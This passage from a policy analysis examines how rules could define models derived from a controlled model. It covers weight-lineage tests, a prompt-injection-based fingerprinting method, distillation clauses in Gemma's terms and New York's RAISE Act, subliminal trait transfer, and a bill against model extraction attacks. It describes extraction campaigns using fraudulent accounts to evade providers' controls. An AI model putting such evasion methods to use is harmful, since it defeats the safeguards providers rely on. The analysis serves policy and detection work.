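Often the tester has only an API and no training record. Hu and colleagues designed a test for this case using prompt injection, which means wording an input to override a model's normal behaviour. The tester picks 300 pairs of ordinary words, such as two animals or two colours. For each pair, a computer search finds a string of text that makes the parent slightly more likely to output one word than the other, and unlikely to output anything else. An unrelated model could easily favour the other word because the difference is slight, but fine-tuning tends not to change which word the model favours because all other words are unlikely.

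The tester then sends each prompt to the suspect 100 times and records which word comes up more often. The score is the share of the 300 preferences that match the parent's. Hu and colleagues scored 13 unrelated models and set the threshold at 1.64 standard deviations above those models' average score. They tested five parents against 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantised models. With black-box access, the test found between 81 and 98 per cent of the derivatives, depending on the parent and the kind of change, and wrongly flagged at most 1.5 per cent of the other models. It also found 64 of 70 models made by merging Llama-3-8B with other models. Most of the derivatives it missed had become much worse at general tasks.

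Doubling the queries to 200 per prompt raised the false positive rate to 9.3 per cent for one parent model, so an agency that sent more queries to be careful would have accused more innocent developers.

Stemma, the test by Zhang and colleagues, checks whether a suspect model repeats the parent's mistakes. Many models give the right answer to a multiple-choice question, so a shared right answer is poor evidence of descent. The tester starts with 3,000 questions and keeps those where the parent consistently chooses the same wrong option, whatever the order of the options, and an unrelated model rarely chooses it. The tester then takes the best 40. The suspect answers each one four times with the options in different positions, giving 160 answers, and the score is the share that match the parent's.

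In one illustration, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, compared with 10 for a separately trained model from the same developer. The test still identified 93.5 per cent of related pairs, at a 1 per cent false positive rate, when the researchers changed how the suspect model ran, for instance by adding instructions, letting it look up documents, or varying the randomness of its answers.

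Zhang and colleagues also ran the prompt-injection test on their own benchmark, and it scored 0.516, barely better than chance. Prompt format, which also hurt the test by Nikolić and colleagues, explains some of the difference. But the score was only 0.615 even when the parent and the suspect both received chat-style prompts. Each team designed its own benchmark and reported its own method as the best, so neither error rate is safe to write into a rule until someone without a competing method has measured both.

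| Test | What the tester needs | Changes to the parent that researchers tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact independence test (Zhu and colleagues) | Both sets of weights, same architecture | Fine-tuning, including 37.5% further training | Found all 69 dependent pairs |
| Training-order test (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | The parent's training order, and queries to the suspect | Fine-tuning, training on ranked answers, averaging fine-tuned copies | p-value at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six of over 40 models |
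| Prompt-injection test (Hu and colleagues) | The parent's weights, and queries to the suspect | Fine-tuning, quantising, merging | Found 81–98%, with at most 1.5% false flags |
| Stemma (Zhang and colleagues) | The parent's next-word scores, and queries to the suspect | Fine-tuning, merging, quantising, further training on another model's text | Found 87.8% at a 1% false positive rate |

Zhang and colleagues call the last change in the Stemma row distillation, but the developers of the distilled models in their benchmark started from an existing model's weights and trained them further on text from a stronger model. One example is a version of Mistral-7B trained on answers from a DeepSeek model. The benchmark correctly counts it as a descendant of Mistral, so the result doesn't show whether Stemma could link D to P.

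### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, Huawei and its critics disputed whether it had reused another model's weights, and the dispute centred on a much cruder measurement than any of these. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), writing as the Honest AGI Community, claimed that Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains several alternative blocks and uses only some of them for any given word. Qwen2.5-14B is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every word. Developers can turn a dense model into a mixture of experts and continue training it, a process called upcycling. The accusation was that Huawei had done this while reporting that it had trained Pangu from scratch.

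Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation, or spread, of the numbers in each attention matrix. Each layer has four of these blocks of weights, which control how a model relates the words in a text to one another. This gave four curves for each model, showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. They put the curves on a common scale and measured the correlation between Pangu's and Qwen's. The correlations for the four kinds of matrix were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, which average to the 0.927 that people argued about.

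They had some supporting evidence. Known fine-tunes of Llama and Qwen models had almost exactly the same curves as their parents. A mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from one of its own dense models also stayed similar to its parent. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B matched in the feed-forward blocks too, the other main part of each layer, while two different Qwen models did not match each other there.

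Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied that it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model and had followed the licence terms of the open-source code it used. Critics of the paper said the same calculation also gave high correlations between models from different companies that nobody suspected of copying.

The paper's numbers make that objection plausible. Most pairs of models correlated much less strongly than Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, but correlations within the Qwen family went as high as 0.9. Developers generally train the different sizes in a family from separate random starts, so a shared training recipe might produce a correlation almost as high as Pangu's with no reuse of weights. The method also discards nearly all the information in a model, reducing 48 layers to 192 numbers, and two curves that both drift upwards with depth will correlate even if the models are unrelated.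 Yoon and colleagues called an independent match extremely unlikely, but they compared only twelve models, which make 66 pairs. Even if all 66 pairs were unrelated and none matched, the false positive rate could still be about 4 per cent.

A better test was possible because both companies had published their weights. The version of the independence test for different architectures compares individual units, and a shared recipe gives no reason for unit 500 in one model to resemble a particular unit in another. Huawei could also have let an outsider inspect copies of Pangu saved early in training. If Pangu had started from random weights, the earliest copies would show that. The correlation of 0.927 justified asking for this evidence but didn't establish descent on its own.

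### Which of A to H the criterion reaches

A, B and C are derivatives under this criterion, and D, E, F, G and H are not. Access to the files should give overwhelming evidence for A and B. C is less certain, because its developer used 50 per cent more compute and the heaviest fine-tuning Zhu and colleagues tested was 37.5 per cent. The OLMo results suggest that traces last well beyond that. The drafter decides separately how much further training should stop a model from counting as a derivative.

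The unrelated models F, G and H are also easier to clear under this criterion than under any based on resemblance, because a direct comparison of weights would classify them as independent of P.

Reuse of weights is the easiest kind of descent to prove because two developers who start separately will not arrive at the same arrangement of units, however similar their data, design or goals. A tester therefore doesn't need a good set of unrelated models for comparison. The evidence is in the weights file, so an accused developer can check the result by running the same test. These advantages shrink when the tester has only API access, unless P's developer can supply the training order.

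The criterion can also cover models that nobody has much reason to restrict. If P were controlled, a tiny model pruned from it would be controlled too, even if any competent developer could train an equally good one from scratch. The same would be true if B were a version of P that its developer had narrowed to sorting hospital records. The only models the US framework exempted for low capability were those weaker than the best open ones.

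The more serious weakness of this rule is that it misses models that gain P's abilities without reusing its weights. Governments restrict P because of those abilities. D's developer obtained some of them by collecting P's answers, and E's developer obtained some from D, yet even a perfect test of the weights would classify both models as independent of P. D could be nearly as capable as P and remain unrestricted, while the small model pruned from P would need a licence.

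The Bureau of Industry and Security knowingly accepted at least part of this gap. It wanted people around the world to keep access to the most advanced models' capabilities through apps and APIs, and the rule put no new limits on that access. D's developer used P through this kind of access.

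## Counting any model trained on the outputs

D's developer never held P's weights, so to cover D, an agreement has to treat training on P's answers as enough to make a model a derivative. The shortest wording would be "any model trained on the outputs of the controlled model". That would also cover a tiny program that a hospital trains to sort referral letters after asking P to label the first 10,000, and a model trained on web pages that happened to include some of P's answers. A Google licence and a New York statute both narrow this criterion, but with almost opposite conditions.

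### Google's wording

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover its open-weight Gemma models, put duties on anyone who distributes Gemma or a "Model Derivative". That term covers modifications to Gemma, works based on Gemma, and any other model "created by transfer of patterns of the weights, parameters, operations, or Output of Gemma" to make that model perform similarly. The definition expressly includes models trained on synthetic data that Gemma generated. It also includes models trained using Gemma's internal signals, so it covers the white-box student that a rule about weights leaves out.

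The words "in order to" in Gemma's terms make the developer's purpose decisive. A hospital that used Gemma to label letters was probably not trying to make its sorting program perform like Gemma. A developer who trained a model on five million Gemma answers in the hope of matching Gemma has made a derivative, even if the resulting model performs badly. Nobody can determine a developer's purpose from a model's weights, so Google would need emails, training plans or other records of the developer's intent. The terms also don't define "perform similarly". If the hospital's program sorts letters as well as Gemma does, Google could argue that it performs similarly at its only task.

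Gemma's answers are not derivatives, and Google claims no rights in them, so someone can publish a million of them as a dataset without attaching Google's terms. A developer who downloads the dataset and trains a model to imitate Gemma has made a derivative under Google's definition, but may never have agreed to the contract that contains it. The terms treat using a Model Derivative as acceptance, so Google would have to argue that the developer accepted them by using the model it trained.

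Anyone who distributes a student model covered by Gemma's terms must pass on Google's use restrictions, even if the model contains none of Gemma's weights. Offering the model through an API counts as distribution. If Google terminates the agreement because of a breach, the licensee must delete every Model Derivative it controls, including any student model it trained from new weights.

Google last modified the terms on 1 April 2026. They apply to the Gemma models listed in an appendix and refer users of Gemma 4 to a separate licence, so this definition covers earlier generations.

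### New York's wording

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is a safety law, not an export control or a licence. It required large developers of "frontier models" to write safety protocols and report incidents. The version she signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It also included any model made by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. The act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

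| Question | Gemma terms | RAISE Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| What must pass from teacher to student? | Patterns of the weights, parameters, operations or output | The larger model or its output, used in supervised learning |
| Does the developer's purpose matter? | Yes, it must be to make the student perform similarly | No |
| Must the student succeed? | No | Yes, its capabilities must be similar or equivalent |
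| Does size matter? | No | Yes, the student must be smaller |
| Is there a minimum cost? | No | Yes, more than $5 million of computing |

New York's test is easier to apply because it does not require proof of intent, but it needs a measure of capability that the act did not supply. Its size condition is also odd, because the clause would not cover D if D had as many weights as P, however closely D matched P. The act did not specify whether "larger" refers to the number of weights, file size or training compute, and these can rank two models differently.

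The $5 million covered only the final training run, priced at average published US cloud rates. The fees D's developer paid for P's answers and the cost of failed experiments would not count. The teacher also had to be a frontier model under the act's main definition, so this rule did not cover a student of a student, such as E.

These limits mattered less than the definition of who had to comply. The duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A company that only distilled models would have had to train, for example, seventeen at $6 million each to pass that total.

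Critics and supporters of the clause both seem to have overlooked this. *New York's RAISE Act* (Eden, 2026), a law firm's assessment, called the clause a trap for start-ups. Its example is a company with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation and must then prepare for disasters that kill a hundred people. That company could not have been a large developer under the signed text, because it did not have $100 million to spend. It also would not have met the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue that Eden himself describes.

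According to Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, legislators included the provision so that the law would still apply to a company such as DeepSeek, which had reportedly trained on larger models' outputs. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million, slightly above the threshold for a distilled model. But the law would have imposed duties on DeepSeek only if its spending on frontier models had also passed $100 million. The law most clearly applied to developers that had already trained models like P and were distilling them into smaller versions, as Google does with Gemini Flash.

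### Why New York removed the clause

The 2026 amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the whole article. The new article defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning by its developer. The definition doesn't mention distillation, so D would be a frontier model only if its own training passed 10²⁶ operations, regardless of its history with P. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

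The reasons on record concern the bill as a whole. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The longer quotation in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (2025) shows that she wanted clarification on points including standard criteria for the safety frameworks that developers publish. Distillation does not appear in that passage.

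New York more likely removed its distillation clause because it adopted California's text. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that the governor's draft replaced the original with wording nearly identical to a California law, SB 53. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* notes that SB 53 has no explicit provision for distilled models. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the clause's removal as part of matching California's definition. Tech:NYC, an industry group, welcomed the alignment in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) because companies would face fewer differences between state laws.

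MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated to keep several provisions that California lacked. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents survived, but the distillation clause did not. New York's experience is evidence that negotiators will give up this criterion for uniformity, but not that the clause is unworkable, because the legislature replaced it before any developer had a record of complying with it.

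### How much training on outputs is enough

Neither definition sets a minimum share of a student's training data that must come from the teacher. A minimum would spare developers who picked up a few stray answers, but even a 1 per cent threshold would miss the best-known example, DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, which carry R1's name and imitate its way of reasoning. DeepSeek made them by training existing open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, or 4 billion tokens if each example averaged 5,000. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models, which supplied several of the starting points, on up to 18 trillion tokens, so R1's contribution would be about 0.02 per cent of the total.

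A drafter could instead measure the share within the last stage of training, which consisted entirely of R1's examples. But that share depends on how developers divide training into stages, which they decide for their own reasons. The number of examples is a better measure than the share because it doesn't fall when the developer adds unrelated text. The threshold would still need to vary by use, since a few thousand well-chosen examples can change a model's style but add little to its knowledge.

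A definition also has to specify what an output is. Models such as R1 write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is often the most useful text to train on. Some developers show customers only a summary of it, which a separate model may have written. A student trained on those summaries learned indirectly from P's reasoning, but someone reading the definition literally could argue that it wasn't trained on P's output. Google's definition refers to the "information content output" that results from operating Gemma, which probably includes reasoning but may not include summaries of it. To cover all of this, a drafter can list the answer, the reasoning, any summary of the reasoning, and the probabilities that the model assigned to each word.

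A teacher model that only grades is a harder case. Suppose a developer has its own model write ten answers to each question, uses P to pick the best, and trains the model to prefer that answer. The student never trains on text that P wrote, but P's judgement shapes it throughout. This is ordinary practice, and Toner lists AI-generated rankings and ratings among the data that leading developers use. Under the RAISE wording, whether the student counted would have depended on the training method. Using P's grades to pick good examples and then training on them is supervised learning, while using the same grades as rewards is reinforcement learning, which engineers usually treat as a separate category.

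Grades can also influence a model indirectly. Hugging Face built a public dataset, FineWeb-Edu, by having Meta's Llama 3 grade roughly half a million web pages for educational value. It trained a small classifier on those grades and kept the pages that the classifier scored highly. Llama 3 did not write these pages, but its grades influenced which ones were selected. Counting every model trained on the dataset as a derivative of Llama 3 would cover many developers who have never used Llama 3. Excluding every kind of grading would exempt a student model trained on millions of P's comparisons. A workable rule might include grades that a developer obtained for its own model's answers and exclude grades used to sort a general collection of text.

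### Text from the web, and models that give the wrong name

P's customers publish its answers on forums, in news articles and in computer code. A developer that collects web pages after P's release will collect some of these answers, usually unlabeled. Under the shortest wording, almost every large model trained from then on is therefore a derivative of P and of every other popular chatbot. Even a careful developer couldn't avoid this, because it has no reliable way to find all of P's text in trillions of words. Google's purpose condition solves the problem. New York's condition may not, because it requires only that the developer used a larger model's output and ended up with similar capabilities.

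Accidental collection can also explain why a model identifies itself as another company's model, which people often take as proof that it was deliberately trained on that model's outputs. In December 2024 users found that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, and many concluded that DeepSeek had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. DeepSeek may have done so, but this behavior is weak evidence of it. A language model has no inner record of who built it, so when a user asks for its name, it produces a likely continuation. After 2022 the web contained a huge number of conversations in which an AI system answered that question by naming ChatGPT or OpenAI. A model trained on enough of them may give the same answer unless its developer trains it to give another name.

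A developer may train on another company's model outputs by accident. In December 2023 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, refused a request with a message that cited OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, said that the web was full of ChatGPT's answers and that the company had accidentally picked some up. He had an interest in calling it an accident, but the problem he described would affect any developer that uses recent web text.

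A model's giving its name as ChatGPT is only weak evidence that it was distilled from ChatGPT. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of models distilled from ChatGPT would give that name, and that 30 per cent of other models trained on recent web text would do the same. If other evidence put the chance of distillation at 10 per cent, hearing the name would raise it only to 18 per cent. A model's giving its own correct name is even weaker evidence that it was not distilled, because developers routinely train their models to do so, whatever text they were trained on before.

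### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can learn traits from another model's outputs even when those traits aren't visible in them, so a criterion limited to outputs with content worth controlling, such as answers about chemistry or computer security, could be too narrow. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any sequence that contained anything else and fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way.

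The effect depended on a shared starting point. It generally disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models, for example when an OpenAI model wrote the numbers and one of Alibaba's Qwen models learned from them. A simplified version of the mathematics explains why. Let Δ_T be the small change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about JΔ_T, where J is the matrix that records how each output responds to a small change in each weight. A student that starts from the same base and takes one small training step towards those outputs, using squared error, changes its weights by

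Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. Comparing the directions of the two changes gives

Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The right-hand side is a square multiplied by a positive number, so the student can't move away from the teacher, and it moves closer unless the chosen inputs reveal no difference between the two. The inputs can be about anything. If the student started from other weights, it would have a different J, and the argument would not apply.

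The result gives drafters a reason not to define outputs by their subject. An inspector who found only numbers in the training data could not rule out that something had passed from one model to the other. But the experiments mostly concerned preferences and general tendencies, and they don't show that a student can learn to design a pathogen from lists of numbers. This mechanism also gives no reason to expect hidden traits of P in D, because D has a different architecture and started from new weights. It matters more when someone trains a copy or fine-tuned version of P further on text from another version, but a rule about weights already covers that model.

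### What tests can establish about a teacher

Tests of descent work least well on models trained only on another model's outputs. The independence test by Zhu and colleagues is designed to treat a distilled student as unrelated to its teacher. The measure in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* can detect a teacher's influence, but only by comparing the student with the model its developer started from. D's developer started from random weights, so there is no earlier model to compare it with.

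TokenPrint, the test by Wu and colleagues, needs no starting model. For each prompt, it takes the 20 most likely next words from each of two models and divides the number of words the lists share by the number of different words across both. Wu and colleagues used it to look for the models whose weights the five R1-Distill models started from, not the teacher whose outputs they were trained on. The average scores behind the rankings were close.

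| R1-Distill model | Score of its documented base | Candidate ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 0.57 | The chat version of the same base, 0.58 |
| Llama-8B | 0.29 | The chat version of the same base, 0.32 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.31 | The documented base, 0.31 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.46 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 0.47 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.26 | Qwen3-0.6B, a later Qwen model, 0.27 |

Differences of 0.01 are too small to show which relative is the parent. For the 7B model, the test correctly identified the mathematical version of Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek had used, while the model's publicly known size and vocabulary pointed to the general version. When the researchers removed the base, its chat version and the other R1-Distill models from the candidates, the top two remaining were almost tied in four of the five cases.

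The 14B result is the most interesting for a rule about outputs, because the model's nearest neighbour had the same teacher but a different starting point. The similarity could come from R1's influence, but it could equally arise because both starting points were Qwen2.5 models, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Training on R1's examples does seem to have changed the models a great deal. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.81 against Alibaba's own chat version, but only 0.57 against DeepSeek's distilled version. The distilled Llama model scored 0.29 against its base, not far above the average of 0.22 for models with no documented relationship. Similarity scores might therefore be high enough to identify the parent of a lightly tuned model but not that of a heavily distilled one.

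Shared training data makes it even harder to prove derivation from resemblance. Several organisations have trained models on the Pile, a public collection of text, using different software, vocabularies and even types of architecture. After correcting for shared vocabulary, Wu and colleagues found scores between 0.35 and 0.43 for pairs of these models, compared with 0.15 for a reference group with no documented relationship. The resemblance appeared within the first 1 per cent of training, before the models could answer factual questions. If D resembles P on this measure, D's developer can reply that both companies collected the same web pages, and a court could not reject that explanation on the score alone.

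In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues tested directly for a named teacher. They assumed that the tester had the student's weights and could query the teacher, which would be a realistic position for a regulator. However, they worked on image models, and language models can resemble each other for many more innocent reasons.

The strongest evidence comes from watermarking a model's text in advance. A developer can do this by making the model slightly favour certain words in a secret pattern that readers don't notice. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a student trained on such text inherits a trace of the pattern. They could detect this training with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when as little as 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked. Like the training-order test, this avoids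 the argument about common data, because an unrelated model should not favour the secret pattern. An agreement could require the developers of controlled models to watermark what their APIs return. But the watermark would not show how the text reached the student. A model might also pick it up from enough of P's answers on public websites, so the developer's intentions would still need separate proof.

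### DeepSeek's models with two parents

The R1-Distill models show why an agreement can't assume that each derivative has one parent. DeepSeek made the six models by training four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two of Meta's Llama models on examples from R1. If an agreement restricted R1, a rule about outputs would cover all six, but a rule about weights would cover none, because they don't contain R1's weights. If the agreement restricted Qwen2.5-32B instead, a rule about weights would cover the R1-Distill model built from it, but a rule about outputs would not, because that model learned from R1's examples.

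The distilled models inherited licence terms from both their teacher and their starting weights. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and expressly allowed distillation. The Qwen models that DeepSeek used came under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is also permissive but requires anyone who passes on the work to keep its notices. The Llama models came under Meta's own licences, which set conditions on naming and redistribution. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B therefore has a teacher with hardly any licence conditions and starting weights with several. DeepSeek's permission to use R1 could not release anyone from Meta's terms. Meta's licence asks for a name that begins with "Llama", but this model's name begins with "DeepSeek".

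In a licence such a conflict is mostly a nuisance, because the downloader can comply with both sets of terms. Under an export control it could decide whether the model may leave the country. The agreement should state that one restricted parent is enough, and that an exemption for one parent doesn't extend to the others. Otherwise a developer could claim that a model with a restricted teacher is exempt because its starting weights were freely published, or that a model with restricted starting weights is exempt because its teacher was freely available.

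OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs. If that is true of R1, the R1-Distill models descend indirectly from OpenAI's models, and whether that should count depends on how many generations an agreement covers. Under New York's RAISE clause, even models trained directly on R1's outputs would not have counted as distilled frontier models, because R1 cost far too little to be a frontier model in the act's main sense.

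### Which of A to H the criterion reaches

| Model | "Trained on P's outputs" | Gemma's definition, applied to P | RAISE distillation clause, applied to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes, as a modification | No |
| B, C | Only if the extra training used P's answers | Yes, as modifications | Only if the extra training amounted to distillation |
| D | Yes | Yes, if the aim was to perform like P | Yes, if smaller, similarly capable and above $5 million |
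| E | No | Unclear | No |
| F | Only through stray web text | No | Probably not |
| G, H | No | No | No |

A rule about outputs can't replace one about weights. If an agreement restricted only models trained on P's outputs, it would cover D but not A, an almost exact copy of P made without further training. Google avoided this by putting both criteria in one definition. It is unclear whether that definition covers E, because "Output" includes what a Model Derivative produces, but the clause on other models refers to the "Output of Gemma". A rule about outputs doesn't cover G, because its developer used P's training data, which P's developer had gathered before P could produce any outputs.

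The entry for F is doubtful because of web text. F's developer trained it from scratch and never used P, but if the developer collected its data after P's release, the data probably includes some of P's answers. A drafter can remove the doubt by covering only outputs that the developer obtained from P, or from someone who had collected them to train a model. That wording covers D, and anyone who buys the answers that D's developer collected, but not F. It also covers much academic work, which Toner describes as commonplace and largely accepted when the researchers are not building a commercial competitor, so a government would probably want to exempt small research models.

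This criterion exists to cover D, but D's origin would be difficult to prove. D doesn't use P's weights and P's answers carry no watermark, so a tester could show at most that D resembles P more than some other models do. P's developer is better able than any outside tester to trace D's origin, because its API logs may show who requested the answers.

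## Restricting the act of extraction instead of the resulting model

A legislature could restrict what D's developer did, training on P's answers in breach of P's terms of service, without restricting D itself. The main American proposal of this kind is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April 2026. It addresses what it calls a "model extraction attack".

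### What counts as an attack

The bill defines an attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

1. It gets around the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
2. It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
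3. It breaches terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to build or improve another model.

The third condition is the broadest. Under it, a customer who signs up with a real name, pays every bill and trains a model on the answers has committed an attack if the terms forbid such training. Breaking some other rule, such as a ban on offensive content, would not meet the condition.

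The bill sets no minimum number of queries and doesn't require the second model to work or even exist, so D's developer could have abandoned the project halfway and still have committed an attack. The word "improve" also includes a developer who used P only to grade another model's answers, a case that New York's reference to supervised learning probably wouldn't have covered.

Other parts of the definition are narrow. The model's owner must be American, keep the weights private and control access by contract, so extraction from an open-weight model would not count as an attack. The definition also assumes that extraction happens by querying, so it probably doesn't cover copying P's weights from a server, even though the bill's opening findings list weights among the things that attackers acquire.

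Because purpose is part of the definition, the bill lists facts from which the government may infer it:

- the volume, structure, pattern, coordination or timing of the queries
- whether they concentrate on particular capabilities
- whether several accounts acted together
- whether the querying lines up with the development of another model

Google's Gemma terms also depend on purpose but include no such list. The list makes the bill easier to enforce, though each fact on it can have an innocent explanation. A company choosing between suppliers may send thousands of near-identical questions about the one skill it needs, from several departments' accounts, shortly before it launches a product. A researcher running one of the lineage tests described earlier might send 100,000 prompts.

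Finally, the bill excludes any training that complies with the owner's terms or has the owner's permission, so the owner decides what is lawful. Two developers could train identical students on the same number of answers, and only one would be an attacker, because their teachers' owners wrote different contracts. An owner could also change its terms and turn a permitted practice into an attack for anyone who continued it.

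### Penalties for people and firms

The penalties fall on "entities of concern", meaning foreign persons or firms that are based in China, Russia or another designated country, or that act under the direction of a firm based there. The definition also includes any foreign person who carries out an attack, so a French company could qualify. An American developer could not, so if D's developer were American, P's owner would have to rely on its contract.

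The government would have 180 days to assess who had carried out attacks. It would then publish an AI Model Extraction Attackers List of people and firms, and could keep it online for up to five years. A committee of officials would vote on whether to add attackers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. The president could also choose to freeze an attacker's American assets.

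The timetable for the vote is odd because the vote covers only attacks that happen after the first assessment is finished, yet it is due within 210 days of enactment. If the assessment took its full 180 days, the committee would have only 30 days of new conduct to consider. Firms accused of earlier attacks could still have their assets frozen, and officials could use their existing powers to add them to the Entity List.

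Even then, the listing might not stop a firm from querying American models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that the Commerce Department doesn't treat API access to a model as a controlled item. A listed firm would find it harder to buy chips, but an American provider could still lawfully answer its queries. CNAS wants Congress to close this gap with a separate bill on remote access.

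### The bill's progress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 after a session on 22 April. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's memo *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the committee moved the main duties from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In June, Huizenga proposed adding the same definition to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

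The House passed its defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. MeriTalk's summary of the technology provisions doesn't mention extraction. In mid-November the two chambers still had to agree on a final bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). On 15 November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass Huizenga's act. By 1 December the push to add technology measures to the defence bill centred on chip exports, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when a new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

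### What a provider's records can prove

To enforce a rule about extraction, a government needs evidence of what somebody did to P, and most of that evidence is on the servers that run P. CNAS sorts the evidence into four types: what the customer asked for, who the customer claimed to be, where the requests came from, and how the customer behaved over time. A developer that serves its own model can see all four.

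Shared training data could innocently explain why D resembles P, but not why thousands of coordinated accounts asked P to write out its reasoning on the same set of problems.

However, the record ends when the answer leaves P's servers, so it doesn't show whether anyone trained on the answer or which model they trained. To connect the accounts to D, an investigator would need D's training files, a witness or a watermark. The bill offers only the match in timing, which is weak evidence because a large AI company is nearly always developing some model. If D's weights were public, P's developer could also test whether D assigns unusually high probability to the answers sent to the suspect accounts, compared with similar answers sent to other customers. A clear difference would be much better evidence than timing.

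The records may also be scattered. Customers can reach some models through a cloud company, which then holds the records, and CNAS notes that Amazon promises its customers not to pass their questions and answers to the model's developer. Routing services send each request to one of several providers under the service's own credentials. Unauthorised resellers mix a distiller's requests with those of ordinary users. CNAS points out that such intermediaries can hide who is asking but not the question, because the model has to process it.

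Providers can also flag innocent users by mistake. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had introduced a new detection system in October with a claimed false positive rate below 0.1 per cent. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured per account, conversation or request. If it is per account, a provider with a million innocent accounts could wrongly flag up to 1,000 of them.

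An accused developer can rerun a test on weights but can't check the accuser's logs, which the accuser has reason not to share because they contain other customers' private questions. A rule that relies on logs could require providers to keep them for a fixed period and let a neutral examiner see them. H.R. 8283 only sets up a voluntary channel for owners to pass information to the Commerce Department.

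### The accusations of February 2026

Two American developers published accusations within eleven days. On 12 February, OpenAI sent the House select committee on China a memorandum that named DeepSeek and, according to CNAS's summary, described evasion methods that changed as OpenAI's defences did. CNAS takes its figures from Anthropic and Google. Google reported more than 100,000 prompts in a single campaign to extract a model's reasoning, but did not say who was responsible.

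Anthropic's report of 23 February was the most detailed. It accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 of those accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

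The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which would not stand out by itself. That helps explain why the bill lists coordination between accounts as evidence of purpose.

The companies' shares of the 16 million exchanges were very unequal. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) gives Anthropic's counts. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited by CNAS, estimated that the exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. The last column divides his estimate in proportion to the counts.

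| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 120–325 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 32–85 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion |

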